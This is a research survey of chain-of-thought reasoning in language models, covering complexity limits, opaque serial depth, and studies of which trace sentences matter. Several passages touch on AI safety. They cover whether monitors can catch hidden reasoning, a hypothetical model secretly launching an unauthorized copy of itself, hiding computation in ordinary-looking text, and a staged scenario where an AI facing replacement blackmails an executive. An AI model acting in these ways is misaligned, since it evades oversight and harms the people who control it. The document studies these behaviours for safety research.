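AI systems settled many open questions in complexity theory in the fall of 2026, so theorems that rest on a conjecture need to be rechecked. One refuted conjecture was the exponential time hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI's refutation gives a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT and similar problems. The chain-of-thought theorems do not use this hypothesis, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't show that fixed-depth circuits can solve the cup problem.

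When Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that $\log n$ steps are too few for some problems, they also assume that L is smaller than the classes P and NL. NL is like L, but the machine may guess, and it succeeds if any sequence of guesses works. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) reports a proof that random choices don't let a machine with logarithmic memory solve any more problems. This leaves open whether L and NL differ, because random choices are weaker than the guesses NL allows.

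Scott Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), describes two results that prove limits on computation. One is $VP \neq VNP$, an algebraic relative of $P \neq NP$. The other is that the fastest possible method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^{2.25}$ operations. The second result is relevant to work by Merrill and Sabharwal, who show that $n$ written steps are not enough to recognize every context-free language, a class that includes many programming languages' grammars, unless all such languages can be recognized in roughly $n^2$ time. The classic fast recognition method takes as long as matrix multiplication, so it is slower than $n^2$.

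Whether $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ differ still appears to be an open question. Most experts have long expected that they do, but the exponential time hypothesis was a standard assumption too, so their expectation is weaker evidence than it was a year ago. If the two classes are equal, the argument about the cups fails. The broader claim that written steps add power at logarithmic precision would still hold as long as some problem in P lies outside $TC^0$.

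### What models learn in training

Training may not find weights that solve a problem, even when such weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal make this point about their own constructions. Li, Liu and colleagues tested what training finds by training transformers from scratch on four tasks, with a separate model for each input length. The models gave only the final answer, wrote the intermediate results first, or were trained with "hints". A model trained with hints had to predict each intermediate result as it read the input, but it could not read its predictions back. Hints thus gave the model similar information to learn from as written steps did, without allowing a longer computation.

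On the five-object permutation task, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Only models that wrote the steps did well. A shallow circuit can add numbers and take the remainder after division by 7, and on that task even models with few layers did well with hints, up to a moderate length. Writing the steps helped a lot on the other two tasks, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a circuit, particularly for models with few layers. With written steps, one layer was enough for the repeated squaring.

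The hints comparison makes it unlikely that written steps help only by giving the model more to learn from. But it does not show that the permutation task is impossible without written steps. In Li, Guo and Andreas's experiments, Pythia-160M learned the task from similar hints, and its 12 layers were more than enough to combine 100 permutations in pairs.

Training can also fail to find a general rule when the model writes out its steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction handles inputs of every length with the same weights, but the transformers that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained to write out running totals did not learn a rule that works for every length.

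### Opaque serial depth

The theorems describe how depth grows with the input, but they do not give a number for a particular model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define such a measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do that does not pass through something people can read, such as a token of its trace.

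They first define the depth of a network with weights $\theta$ as

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\;\text{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute the same function and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. The size of $C$ may be at most polynomial in the number of weights. Otherwise, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. For a language model, the measurement starts again at every readable token.

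Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1) and sets negative results to zero (1), for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1), adds them in pairs (2) and sets negative results to zero (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds them in pairs (2), for a depth of 3.

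The total is $2+4+3=9$. This is an upper bound because a shallower circuit might compute the same function, and finding the shallowest one is generally intractable.

The researchers did the same calculation by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models. The 1B model has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers adds 169 to the depth. In the other four, attention covers the whole text of $T$ tokens, and each layer adds $151 + 2\log_2 T$. Reading in the token and choosing the next one add another 48.

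| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | At maximum text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

The length of the text hardly affects the bound, but changing the design can affect it much more. In the formulas below, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the number of entries in each activation vector and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps. The last column gives examples for $L=50$, $D=4{,}096$, $T=100{,}000$ and $T_{\text{cot}}=1{,}000$. It omits constant factors, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

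| Design | Opaque serial depth grows as | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer with a readable trace | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 1,450 |
| Recurrent network | $(L+T)\log D$ | 1.2 million |
| Transformer with latent thoughts | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ | 1.45 million |

A model with latent thoughts feeds its final activations back into the bottom layer instead of choosing a token. If people can't read those activations, the whole chain of thought counts as a single opaque computation. With a memory that stores activations from one conversation to the next, these three quantities no longer set a limit.

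The entry for recurrent networks overstates the opaque depth of some designs. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that for designs such as Mamba and DeltaNet, a shallow circuit can compute the same result in parallel. The circuit can combine the updates before applying them, much like the cup swaps. The opaque depth of these networks is therefore only moderately higher than that of a comparable transformer.

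Sheffield and colleagues, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, mainly change the rule for what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, or judging by how developers trained the model. Sheffield and colleagues want a measure that a developer can calculate before training. They count a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, if it belongs to the original vocabulary, and if nobody has changed the model to treat tokens as another kind of data. This rule excludes an invented vocabulary for reasoning but includes ordinary text, even if reinforcement learning later makes that text unintelligible, so a low value of the measure does not guarantee a legible trace.

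They also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and they limit the circuit to $10^{26}$ gates. One such gate can do several of the earlier operations at once. With this and some other savings, their bound for Gemma 3 1B is

$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954,$$

compared with 4,490 before. The model is the same, so figures are comparable only if they use the same definition and similar effort to find a shallow circuit.

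By the new measure, no open-weight model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that continued scaling of standard transformers would double the depth only every three to four years. Running the same layers $k$ times before each token would multiply the depth by $k$, and using 1,000 latent thoughts would multiply it by 1,000.

A high depth figure can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is unusually high, largely because each of its 61 layers performs a series of rescaling operations twice. Each series has a depth of about 100, which adds up to about 12,200 across the model. A series works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can hardly contain hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

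### When a task forces a model to write

Korbak and colleagues' claim that long chains of dependent steps have to pass through the trace can now be put as an argument:

1. Between one readable token and the next, the model can do a computation of depth at most $D$.
2. The task requires a computation deeper than $D$, even with the best method.
3. So the model has to pass some intermediate results through readable tokens.
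4. People can understand these results by reading the tokens.

The limit $D$ is fairly well established for models whose design is public. The published figures are upper bounds, so the true limit may be lower, which would strengthen the argument. But outsiders can't calculate $D$ for commercial models whose design is secret.

It is much harder to show that a task needs more depth than the model has. Complexity theory offers candidates, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning when each choice affects the chances of what happens next. But researchers have only conjectured that such problems have no shallow solution, and the conjecture is about how depth grows with the size of the input. It does not establish that a particular planning problem requires a depth of 12,000. A model may also get most cases right with a shallow rule of thumb, even if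 no shallow method solves every case.

Combining cup swaps in pairs takes 17 rounds for a list of 128,000 swaps. Gemma 3 27B accepts about that many tokens and has 62 layers. Even if $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ differ, the theorem does not rule out a model of that depth solving every list that fits in its input. The general-purpose models in the previous section failed on much shorter lists, so what they had learned limited them before their depth did.

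Some tasks that look serial also have shortcuts. Li, Liu and colleagues' squaring task starts with a number $r$ and squares it $n$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime $p$. For $r=3$, $p=7$ and $n=10$, direct calculation takes ten squarings, each of which needs the result of the one before. The shortcut is to treat the answer as the remainder of $3^{2^{10}}$ after division by 7, because the remainders of powers of 3 repeat every six powers. Since $2^{10}=1{,}024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6, the answer is the same as for $3^4=81$, which is 4. For large $n$, this avoids nearly all of the squarings. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the task does not exactly meet the conditions of the hardness assumption behind it. Cryptographers block this shortcut by using a modulus whose factors are secret.

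Even when a task needs more depth than one forward pass provides, the model may not have to write much. A task of serial depth $S$ needs at least $S/D$ forward passes, where $D$ is the maximum serial depth of one pass. For a computation of depth one million and Gemma 3 27B's bound of 11,662, that is 86 passes, or a trace of a few sentences. In practice it would probably take more, because a token from Gemma's vocabulary of 262,144 can carry only 18 bits of information. Still, a model could in principle do thousands of steps of computation between two words.

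A model may need its written tokens to complete a computation even when people can't understand them. In Li, Liu and colleagues' proof, the trace is a string of zeros and ones that makes sense only to someone who has the circuit diagram. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect real traces to be more readable because models first learn to write by imitating people. They add that much more reinforcement learning could make traces less readable, and that a transformer could in principle learn to hide a computation in ordinary-looking text.

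Sheffield and colleagues apply the argument to harmful plans. They expect that a task such as secretly starting an unauthorized copy of a model inside a company would take a lot of serial thought, since the model would have to develop and revise a strategy. A model with little opaque depth would have to do some of this thinking in its trace, where a monitor could notice it. This is plausible for long and unfamiliar plans, but nobody has measured how much depth they take. Sheffield and colleagues accept that models can do some harmful things without much hidden serial reasoning.

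## How reasoning traces break a problem into parts

To track a list of cup swaps, a model only has to follow the steps it is given. For most hard problems, it has to find the parts itself. Theorems about written steps show how much a model could compute by writing out steps, but not how a trained model divides up a problem or whether it does so well.

### Splitting a problem and listing steps

Decomposition means splitting a problem into subproblems and combining their results. The rule for combining them matters as much as the split. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple example, splitting long additions into blocks of digits. To add 412,350 and 236,149, a model can add 412 and 236, then 350 and 149, and join the results to get 648,499. The same method fails for 412,850 + 236,349, because the right-hand blocks add up to 1,199 and the extra 1 must be carried into the left-hand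 block. Only 23.3% of the test sums, which had 8 to 23 digits, had no carry between blocks. On the rest, a model could add every block correctly and still get the wrong total by ignoring a carry.

A long trace does not necessarily break a problem into parts. A model that writes down the five cups after every swap produces many steps, but it is only working through the list of swaps. If it cuts the list in half, finds a combined rule for each half and applies one after the other, it has split the problem. Similarly, the labeling rules in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) count a step as setting a subgoal only if the model explicitly proposes an intermediate target before working on it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) also distinguishes forward chaining, which combines known facts, from backward chaining, which breaks a goal into the conditions that must be true first. These labels describe the text, but a model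 could also split a problem in its activations without writing this down, or write a plan and not follow it.

### The shape of DeepSeek-R1's traces

DeepSeek-R1 was the first highly capable reasoning model with a public trace. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, read its traces and found that they usually go through four stages:

1. **Problem definition.** The model restates the problem and what it has to find.
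2. **Bloom cycle.** It splits the problem into subproblems and reaches a first answer. This is usually the longest cycle.
3. **Reconstruction cycles.** It reconsiders what it did, often starting with "wait" or "alternatively". There can be many of these cycles.
4. **Final decision.** It settles on an answer.

One example from Marjanović and colleagues is a grade-school problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber. R1 works out the blue, the white and the total, which is 3 bolts. It then goes back several times to the phrase "half that much", checks whether it could mean half of something else, and gets 3 again. They call this rumination. It lengthens the trace without adding a new part to the solution.

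In a harder example, R1 has to count the ways to seat eight people around a table when three of them want to sit together and rotations count as the same seating. R1 first treats the three as one block. This leaves six units, which can sit in $5! = 120$ ways, and the three can change places within the block in $3! = 6$ ways. The product, 720, is correct. R1 then tries a different split, fixing the seat of one of the three, Pierre, and placing the other two around him. It gets 240, the number of seatings with Pierre in the middle of the trio. There are another 240 with him at each end, so a complete count would again give 720. But R1 returns to 240 in its 13th cycle and gets 480 in its 20th. The arithmetic is easy throughout, but the second split does not cover every case, much as adding in blocks ignores the carry.

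To see how general the pattern is, the researchers had GPT-4o label 400 traces from four kinds of task and checked the labels themselves. Restating the problem and settling on an answer took about the same amount of text in every task, while the amount of reconsideration varied a lot. The pattern may be partly due to DeepSeek's choice of training examples, some of which people had corrected by hand. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasons in a similar way, but OpenAI's gpt-oss reasons very differently.

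### Trace length and accuracy

Marjanović and colleagues also had R1 solve each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME 50 times, and sorted the traces for each problem by length. Accuracy tended to rise with length up to a point and then fall. Multiplication showed the same pattern for numbers of 7 to 11 digits. R1 always succeeded with up to 6 digits and almost always failed with more than 12, whatever the length of the trace.

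This doesn't show that writing more causes mistakes, because a model that has already gone wrong may keep writing when it can't correct its error. The researchers found reasoning traces that fit this pattern, and others in which R1 reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) gives better evidence of harm because it includes an editing experiment. It maps the traces of ten reasoning models as branching paths and measures the fraction of steps on branches that the model abandoned. This fraction predicted wrong answers better than length did. When the researchers cut the failed branches out of a trace, accuracy improved significantly, so an abandoned attempt, such as a bad split of the problem, can apparently mislead the model even after it has moved on.

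### Behaviors that help a model learn

Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model already does at least occasionally. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used this to explain why the same training helps some models much more than others. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with $(30-25+3)\times 4$. Both models played poorly at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

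The researchers looked for four behaviors in the traces:

- **Verification**: checking a result, for example by noting that $8 \times 35 = 280$ is too high.
- **Backtracking**: explicitly giving up an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting**: proposing an intermediate target.
- **Backward chaining**: working from the goal. Since 32 is $8 \times 4$, for instance, it is enough to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3.

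Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama before the training began, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. To test whether the behaviors were responsible, the researchers first trained Llama on example traces that contained them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. It did equally well when all the example traces ended in wrong answers, so neither the gains nor the behaviors depended on correct solutions in the examples. Llama stayed at roughly 30 to 35% when the examples had an empty trace or one filled with placeholder tokens to the same length, which indicates that longer traces alone did not help.

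When the examples contained all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining, the two that split a problem up. Those two persisted when the examples paired either of them only with backtracking. The reduction may be partly due to Countdown, where a model can do well by trying many combinations and checking each one. Subgoal setting and backward chaining might be more useful for proofs or large programs, where guessing is less useful, but this experiment did not test that.

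### Measuring the importance of one sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured whether a particular sentence affected the answer, which counting behaviors does not show. They had a model continue the same trace many times. The model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and they used ten math problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

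For a sentence $S_i$, the procedure is:

1. Keep the trace up to and including $S_i$, let the model finish it 100 times, and record the answers $A_{S_i}$.
2. Cut the trace just before $S_i$ and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence $T_i$ and ends in an answer $A'_{S_i}$.
3. Keep only the continuations from step 2 in which $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$, written $T_i \not\approx S_i$. A separate model that turns sentences into vectors decides this.
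4. Compare the two sets of answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q] = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$ is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose 90% of continuations end in the answer 19 and 10% in 20 when the sentence is present, but 40% end in 19 and 60% in 20 when a different sentence replaces it. The sentence's importance is then $0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.9} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} \approx 0.75$.

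By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express doubt, including those that backtrack, mattered more than sentences that recall facts or do calculations. The result was similar for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, had instead rated calculations as more important. It gives plans low scores because the model has to answer before it can carry them out.

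### One problem, sentence by sentence

One of the problems asks how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero does not count. This is how the trace proceeds, with sentences numbered from 0:

| Sentences | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Restates the problem, recalls that each digit is four bits, and plans to count the digits and multiply by 4 |
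| 5–8 | Counts five digits and gets 20 bits |
| 9–11 | Asks whether this always works and decides that it does |
| 12 | Proposes checking, either by converting the number or by looking for leading zeros |
| 13 | Proposes finding the number's decimal value and then how many bits that value needs |
| 14–19 | Writes the number as $6\times16^4 + 6\times16^3 + 6\times16^2 + 6\times16 + 6$ |
| 20–33 | Works out the five terms and adds them to get 419,430 |
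| 34–41 | Finds that this lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$, so it needs 19 bits |
| 42–45 | Notices the conflict with 20 |
| 46–63 | Repeats the conversion and gets 19 again |
| 64–73 | Suggests that leading zeros explain the difference, then goes back and forth about it |

The chance that a new continuation would end in the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Sentence 13 raised it sharply and had the highest importance in the trace. It splits the problem into two parts that the model can solve reliably, and the arithmetic follows from that split.

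Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote at this point in other continuations. Two proposed converting the number and led to the right answer. The other three led to a wrong answer, and one of them gave the first digit as 0110. That sentence included the leading zero, so the model could have finished with $3 + 4\times4 = 19$. Having the decisive fact in the text was therefore not enough without a plan that used it.

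The researchers also traced how the parts fit together by blocking the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measuring how much its predictions for later sentences changed. Blocking sentence 12, where the model questions the first answer, markedly changed the predictions for sentence 43, where it compares the two results, and sentence 66, where it explains the difference. Blocking the decimal value in sentence 32 affected the later recheck of that value. The model was apparently using its earlier results when it compared and checked them. The method is rough. Its results correlated only weakly with those from resampling across the 20 traces (0.20 on average), and blocking attention puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training.

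### When a removed idea comes back

Suppose the model replaces sentence 13 with something else but proposes the decimal conversion five sentences later. Most continuations will still reach 19, and sentence 13 will look unimportant even though the idea in it was essential. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, correct for this by resampling again each time the idea reappears. The number of rounds it survives is its resilience. They then measure importance using only continuations from which the idea is absent throughout:

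$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

They tested this on four open reasoning models in a staged scenario where an AI system facing replacement can blackmail an executive. The original measure rated all kinds of sentence about equally. The new one singled out sentences that form a plan, while statements about the system's own survival disappeared after a few rounds and had almost no effect on the decision. This supports the earlier finding about plans in a very different task. However, continuations in which an idea never comes up may differ in other ways, for example because the model took a path on which the idea was irrelevant, and the corrected formula attributes the whole difference to the missing idea.

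Macar and colleagues also question experiments in which researchers insert sentences they wrote into a trace. In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored 24.5% of handwritten sentences as they continued reasoning, compared with 11.4% of sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point. Handwritten sentences also changed the final decision much less. A small effect from an artificial edit is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores its trace. On math problems, however, the model ignored only 9.2% of the handwritten sentences as it continued, compared with 32.3% of its own. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

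### Can a reader see which steps matter?

It took hundreds of continuations to find that sentence 13 was the turning point. Anyone who reads a trace to see how a model solved a problem hopes to find such points from the text alone. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) examines a geometry problem in which the model suggests at step 220 that the problem setup may contain an error, and at step 305 that the coordinates of point A may be wrong. The two steps look equally useful, but step 220 did not change the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while step 305 raised it from about 52% to 94%.

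Their measure is the advantage of a step, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the chance that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from the text $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that chance after it adds step $a$. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the advantage shows whether a step made that answer more or less likely, and it doesn't change when probability shifts only among other answers.

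Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six math benchmarks and had Qwen3 models of three sizes answer each one ten times, mostly with thinking mode off to keep the traces shorter. They resampled 50 times at every step and called a step consequential if it made a lasting difference of more than 10 percentage points. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, only about 1.8% of steps were consequential with thinking mode off, and about 0.5% with it on.

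They then asked other Qwen models to pick out these steps, giving each judge the question, the correct answer, the whole response and the step to rate. They also fine-tuned models as critics on the measured values. They scored both judges and critics by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged steps that are consequential as a model flags more steps. Guessing scores about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the measured values contain sampling noise. The researchers therefore estimated the highest achievable score by testing half of the samples against the other half.

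The best judge without fine-tuning, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. The fine-tuned critics did better, but mainly on responses with a wrong answer:

| | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Estimated ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

The models often went wrong in the step that stated the final answer, so a critic could do fairly well on wrong answers by flagging that step. This may partly explain why the critics scored better on wrong answers. In correct solutions, where a reader would look for the idea that solved the problem, the critics found few clues. Larger critics did hardly any better, which suggests that the information is mostly missing from the text. But the largest critic had 32 billion parameters, and Du and colleagues did not test whether a leading commercial model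 could do better.

### Turning points and necessary work

A model can need a step even when that step has a low advantage. In the cup problem, a model that reliably writes the correct arrangement after each swap has the same chance of success before and after every row, so each row has an advantage of zero even though the next row depends on it. Du and colleagues make the same point about evaluating a logical expression one piece at a time.

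They also derive how the advantage relates to the effect of replacing a step with a different one:

$$A_{\text{replace}}(s,a) = \frac{A(s,a)}{1-\pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the chance that the model writes step $a$ at that point. If it writes the step 90% of the time and the advantage is 0.05, replacing the step lowers the chance of reaching the same answer by 0.5. A good way of splitting a problem can therefore look unimportant simply because the model nearly always finds it. Bogdan and colleagues' planning sentences stood out on problems that the model solved only some of the time, where a different plan was a real possibility.

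This affects another of Du and colleagues' conclusions. With thinking mode on, the smallest model was likely to succeed from the first step in 61% of responses, up from 24%, and they infer that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But $V$ is the chance of success when the model writes a full trace, so a high starting value is just as consistent with a model that reliably splits the problem and works through the parts in writing. Resampling cannot distinguish these two cases, because in both the model is free to write whatever steps it needs.

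## Written reasoning as computation and as memory

A written reasoning trace could help a model in two ways. It may carry out computation that the next answer or command requires, which is the role the theorems describe. It may also serve as notes that the model can consult later. For example, an assistant that writes "beta.log is unlocked, so I can move it" decides its next command and also records that the file is unlocked, which it could use five commands later. To learn what the written steps are for, researchers can control when a model may reason and how much of its earlier reasoning it can still read.

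Mouseli and Moayedi designed their file-lock task to separate these two roles.

### Reasoning again or rereading old reasoning

The environment has three log files and a fourth file, report.txt. The model issues one command per turn and has at most eight turns. It has to archive the unlocked log files without touching locked ones, and leave report.txt locked at the end. The background job toggles the lock on a random file after the second, fourth and sixth commands. The model can check whether one file is locked, but this uses a turn.

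Both models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, can run with reasoning on or off without changing their weights. With reasoning on, the model writes a trace and then a short reply that ends in a command, often with a sentence of explanation. The researchers also varied whether later prompts kept only the commands from earlier turns, the replies without the traces, or both the replies and the traces. The opening list, the announcements and the commands stayed in the prompt throughout, so deleting old reasoning never removed a fact that the model needed.

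The main measure is the violation rate $V$, the share of attempts to move or delete a file still in the logs folder that involve a locked file. The last column comes from longer episodes with sixteen turns and seven toggles.

| Reasoning before each command | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, sixteen turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
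| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Commands and replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Commands, replies and traces | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

For Qwen3-8B in the shorter episodes, the effects of generating reasoning and of retaining it are

$$\Delta_{\text{gen}} = 22.8 - 1.9 = 20.9, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ret}} = 1.9 - 1.4 = 0.5$$

percentage points. The second is too small to distinguish from zero. With 95% confidence, retaining the reasoning had at most 7.6% of the effect of generating it. For Qwen3.5-9B this upper limit is 44%, so the ordering is the same but much less certain. Reasoning before each command reduced violations at every size of Qwen3 that the researchers tried, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

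Qwen3-8B completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without it, so it did not avoid violations by doing very little. Without reasoning, it checked locks about three times per episode, roughly twice as often as with reasoning, so its failures were not due to neglecting to check.

Retained reasoning still helped. Over sixteen turns, it reduced Qwen3-8B's violation rate by nearly 3 points, even though the model also reasoned before each command. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate in the shorter episodes from 53% to 65%, apparently because the model locked report.txt in more of them. It also shortened new traces. Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters per turn when it could read its old traces and about 8,300 when it couldn't, which suggests that it repeated much of its work without them.

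The notes helped most when the model could not reason at the moment of acting. The researchers took 400 saved decisions per model from episodes where it had reasoned, and made it choose the next command immediately. Without its earlier traces and replies, Qwen3-8B committed about 5 violations per 100 decisions and Qwen3.5-9B about 10. With them, each committed about 1. The short replies alone produced nearly all of the improvement. But Qwen3.5-9B avoided violations partly by acting less. With the notes and no new reasoning, it made 24 safe moves, compared with 67 when it reasoned without notes.

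A further test shows how easily the role of reasoning as computation can be confused with its role as memory. With the history presented as plain text instead of in the chat format, retaining earlier reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 17.7% to 7.6%. But in this format the model tended to copy the pattern of its history. It wrote almost no reasoning in 87% of its turns when it saw only bare commands, compared with 13% when it saw earlier reasoning. The old text was mainly prompting the model to reason again, so this comparison provides little evidence about memory.

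### When a note goes out of date

To test what happens when a lock changes after a model has noted its state, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 150 points per model at which an earlier reply had correctly stated whether a file was locked. They ran each history in two versions, identical except that one ended with an announcement that the background job had toggled that file's lock. The toggle locked the file in half of the cases, which made moving it a violation, and unlocked it in the other half.

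The table shows how many times out of 75 the model moved the file, first without the toggle and then with it. The earlier replies remained in the prompt.

| | Toggle locks the file | Toggle unlocks the file |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no new reasoning | 36 → 31 | 3 → 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, new reasoning | 52 → 21 | 0 → 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no new reasoning | 33 → 17 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, new reasoning | 40 → 1 | 0 → 8 |

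Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B mostly carried on as if nothing had happened. It moved the newly locked file 31 times, whereas it did so only 10 times when the researchers removed the notes, so an outdated note was worse than none. To summarize the response, the researchers average the changes in the right direction. For Qwen3-8B with new reasoning this gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{52-21}{75} + \frac{19-0}{75}\right) \approx 0.33,$$

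compared with 0.07 without it. For Qwen3.5-9B, new reasoning raised the figure from 0.11 to 0.31.

The model's direct answers about the locks also tend to favor old values. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether a file was locked and measured how well its answers separated locked files from unlocked ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Without reasoning, it scored 0.99 when the last written value was still correct but 0.28 after an odd number of toggles, so its answers in the toggled cases usually matched the outdated value. With its own reasoning, it scored 0.77 on those cases. Reasoning did not help Qwen3.5-9B, which stayed at 0.56 on them.

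New reasoning fell well short of fixing the problem in Qwen3-8B. In all 21 cases where the model reasoned and still moved the newly locked file, that file had already been toggled earlier in the episode, and the model wrongly concluded that it was unlocked. In 11 of these traces, it wrote that the job had toggled the file "again". The model may have confused the new event with the old one. To test this, the researchers labeled each announcement with the command it followed and added a sentence explaining that each line was a separate event. In a side-by-side comparison, the new wording cut these unsafe moves from 26 to 13 of 75, though it did not reveal whether any file was locked. It had no clear effect when the model did not reason. In these cases, then, the model failed to combine the events correctly, even though all of them were in its context. In most of these tests, however, the researchers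 had inserted the final toggle into a saved history, so the rates may differ from those in an ordinary run.

### Why a correct table is not enough

If reasoning helps by working out which files are locked, giving the model that information should help just as much. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this on 400 saved histories per model. Before the model issued its next command, they gave it one of five things: nothing, a row of dots as long as its own reasoning, its reasoning from a different episode, an accurate table of every file's lock and location, or its own reasoning about this history. Each entry in the results gives violations out of attempts. These rates can't be compared with those from full episodes, because the histories start at the third turn and the model had reasoned its way through them up to that point.

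| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| Its own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The dots had no effect, so extra tokens alone do not explain the benefit in these models. Fluent reasoning about the wrong files did not help either. With the table in context, both models reported the locks almost perfectly when asked, yet they often went on to move a file that the table listed as locked. The table also led Qwen3-8B to issue 148 move commands instead of 79 and to check a lock 18 times instead of 155. Its violations per attempt fell, but the total rose from 21 to 32.

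Besides knowing that a file is locked, the model has to connect this to the rule and choose a command accordingly. Several other results support this. In the full episodes without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the last written value was "locked" and nothing had changed since, so the model didn't need to track state. Reasoning almost eliminated violations on files whose lock had never changed.

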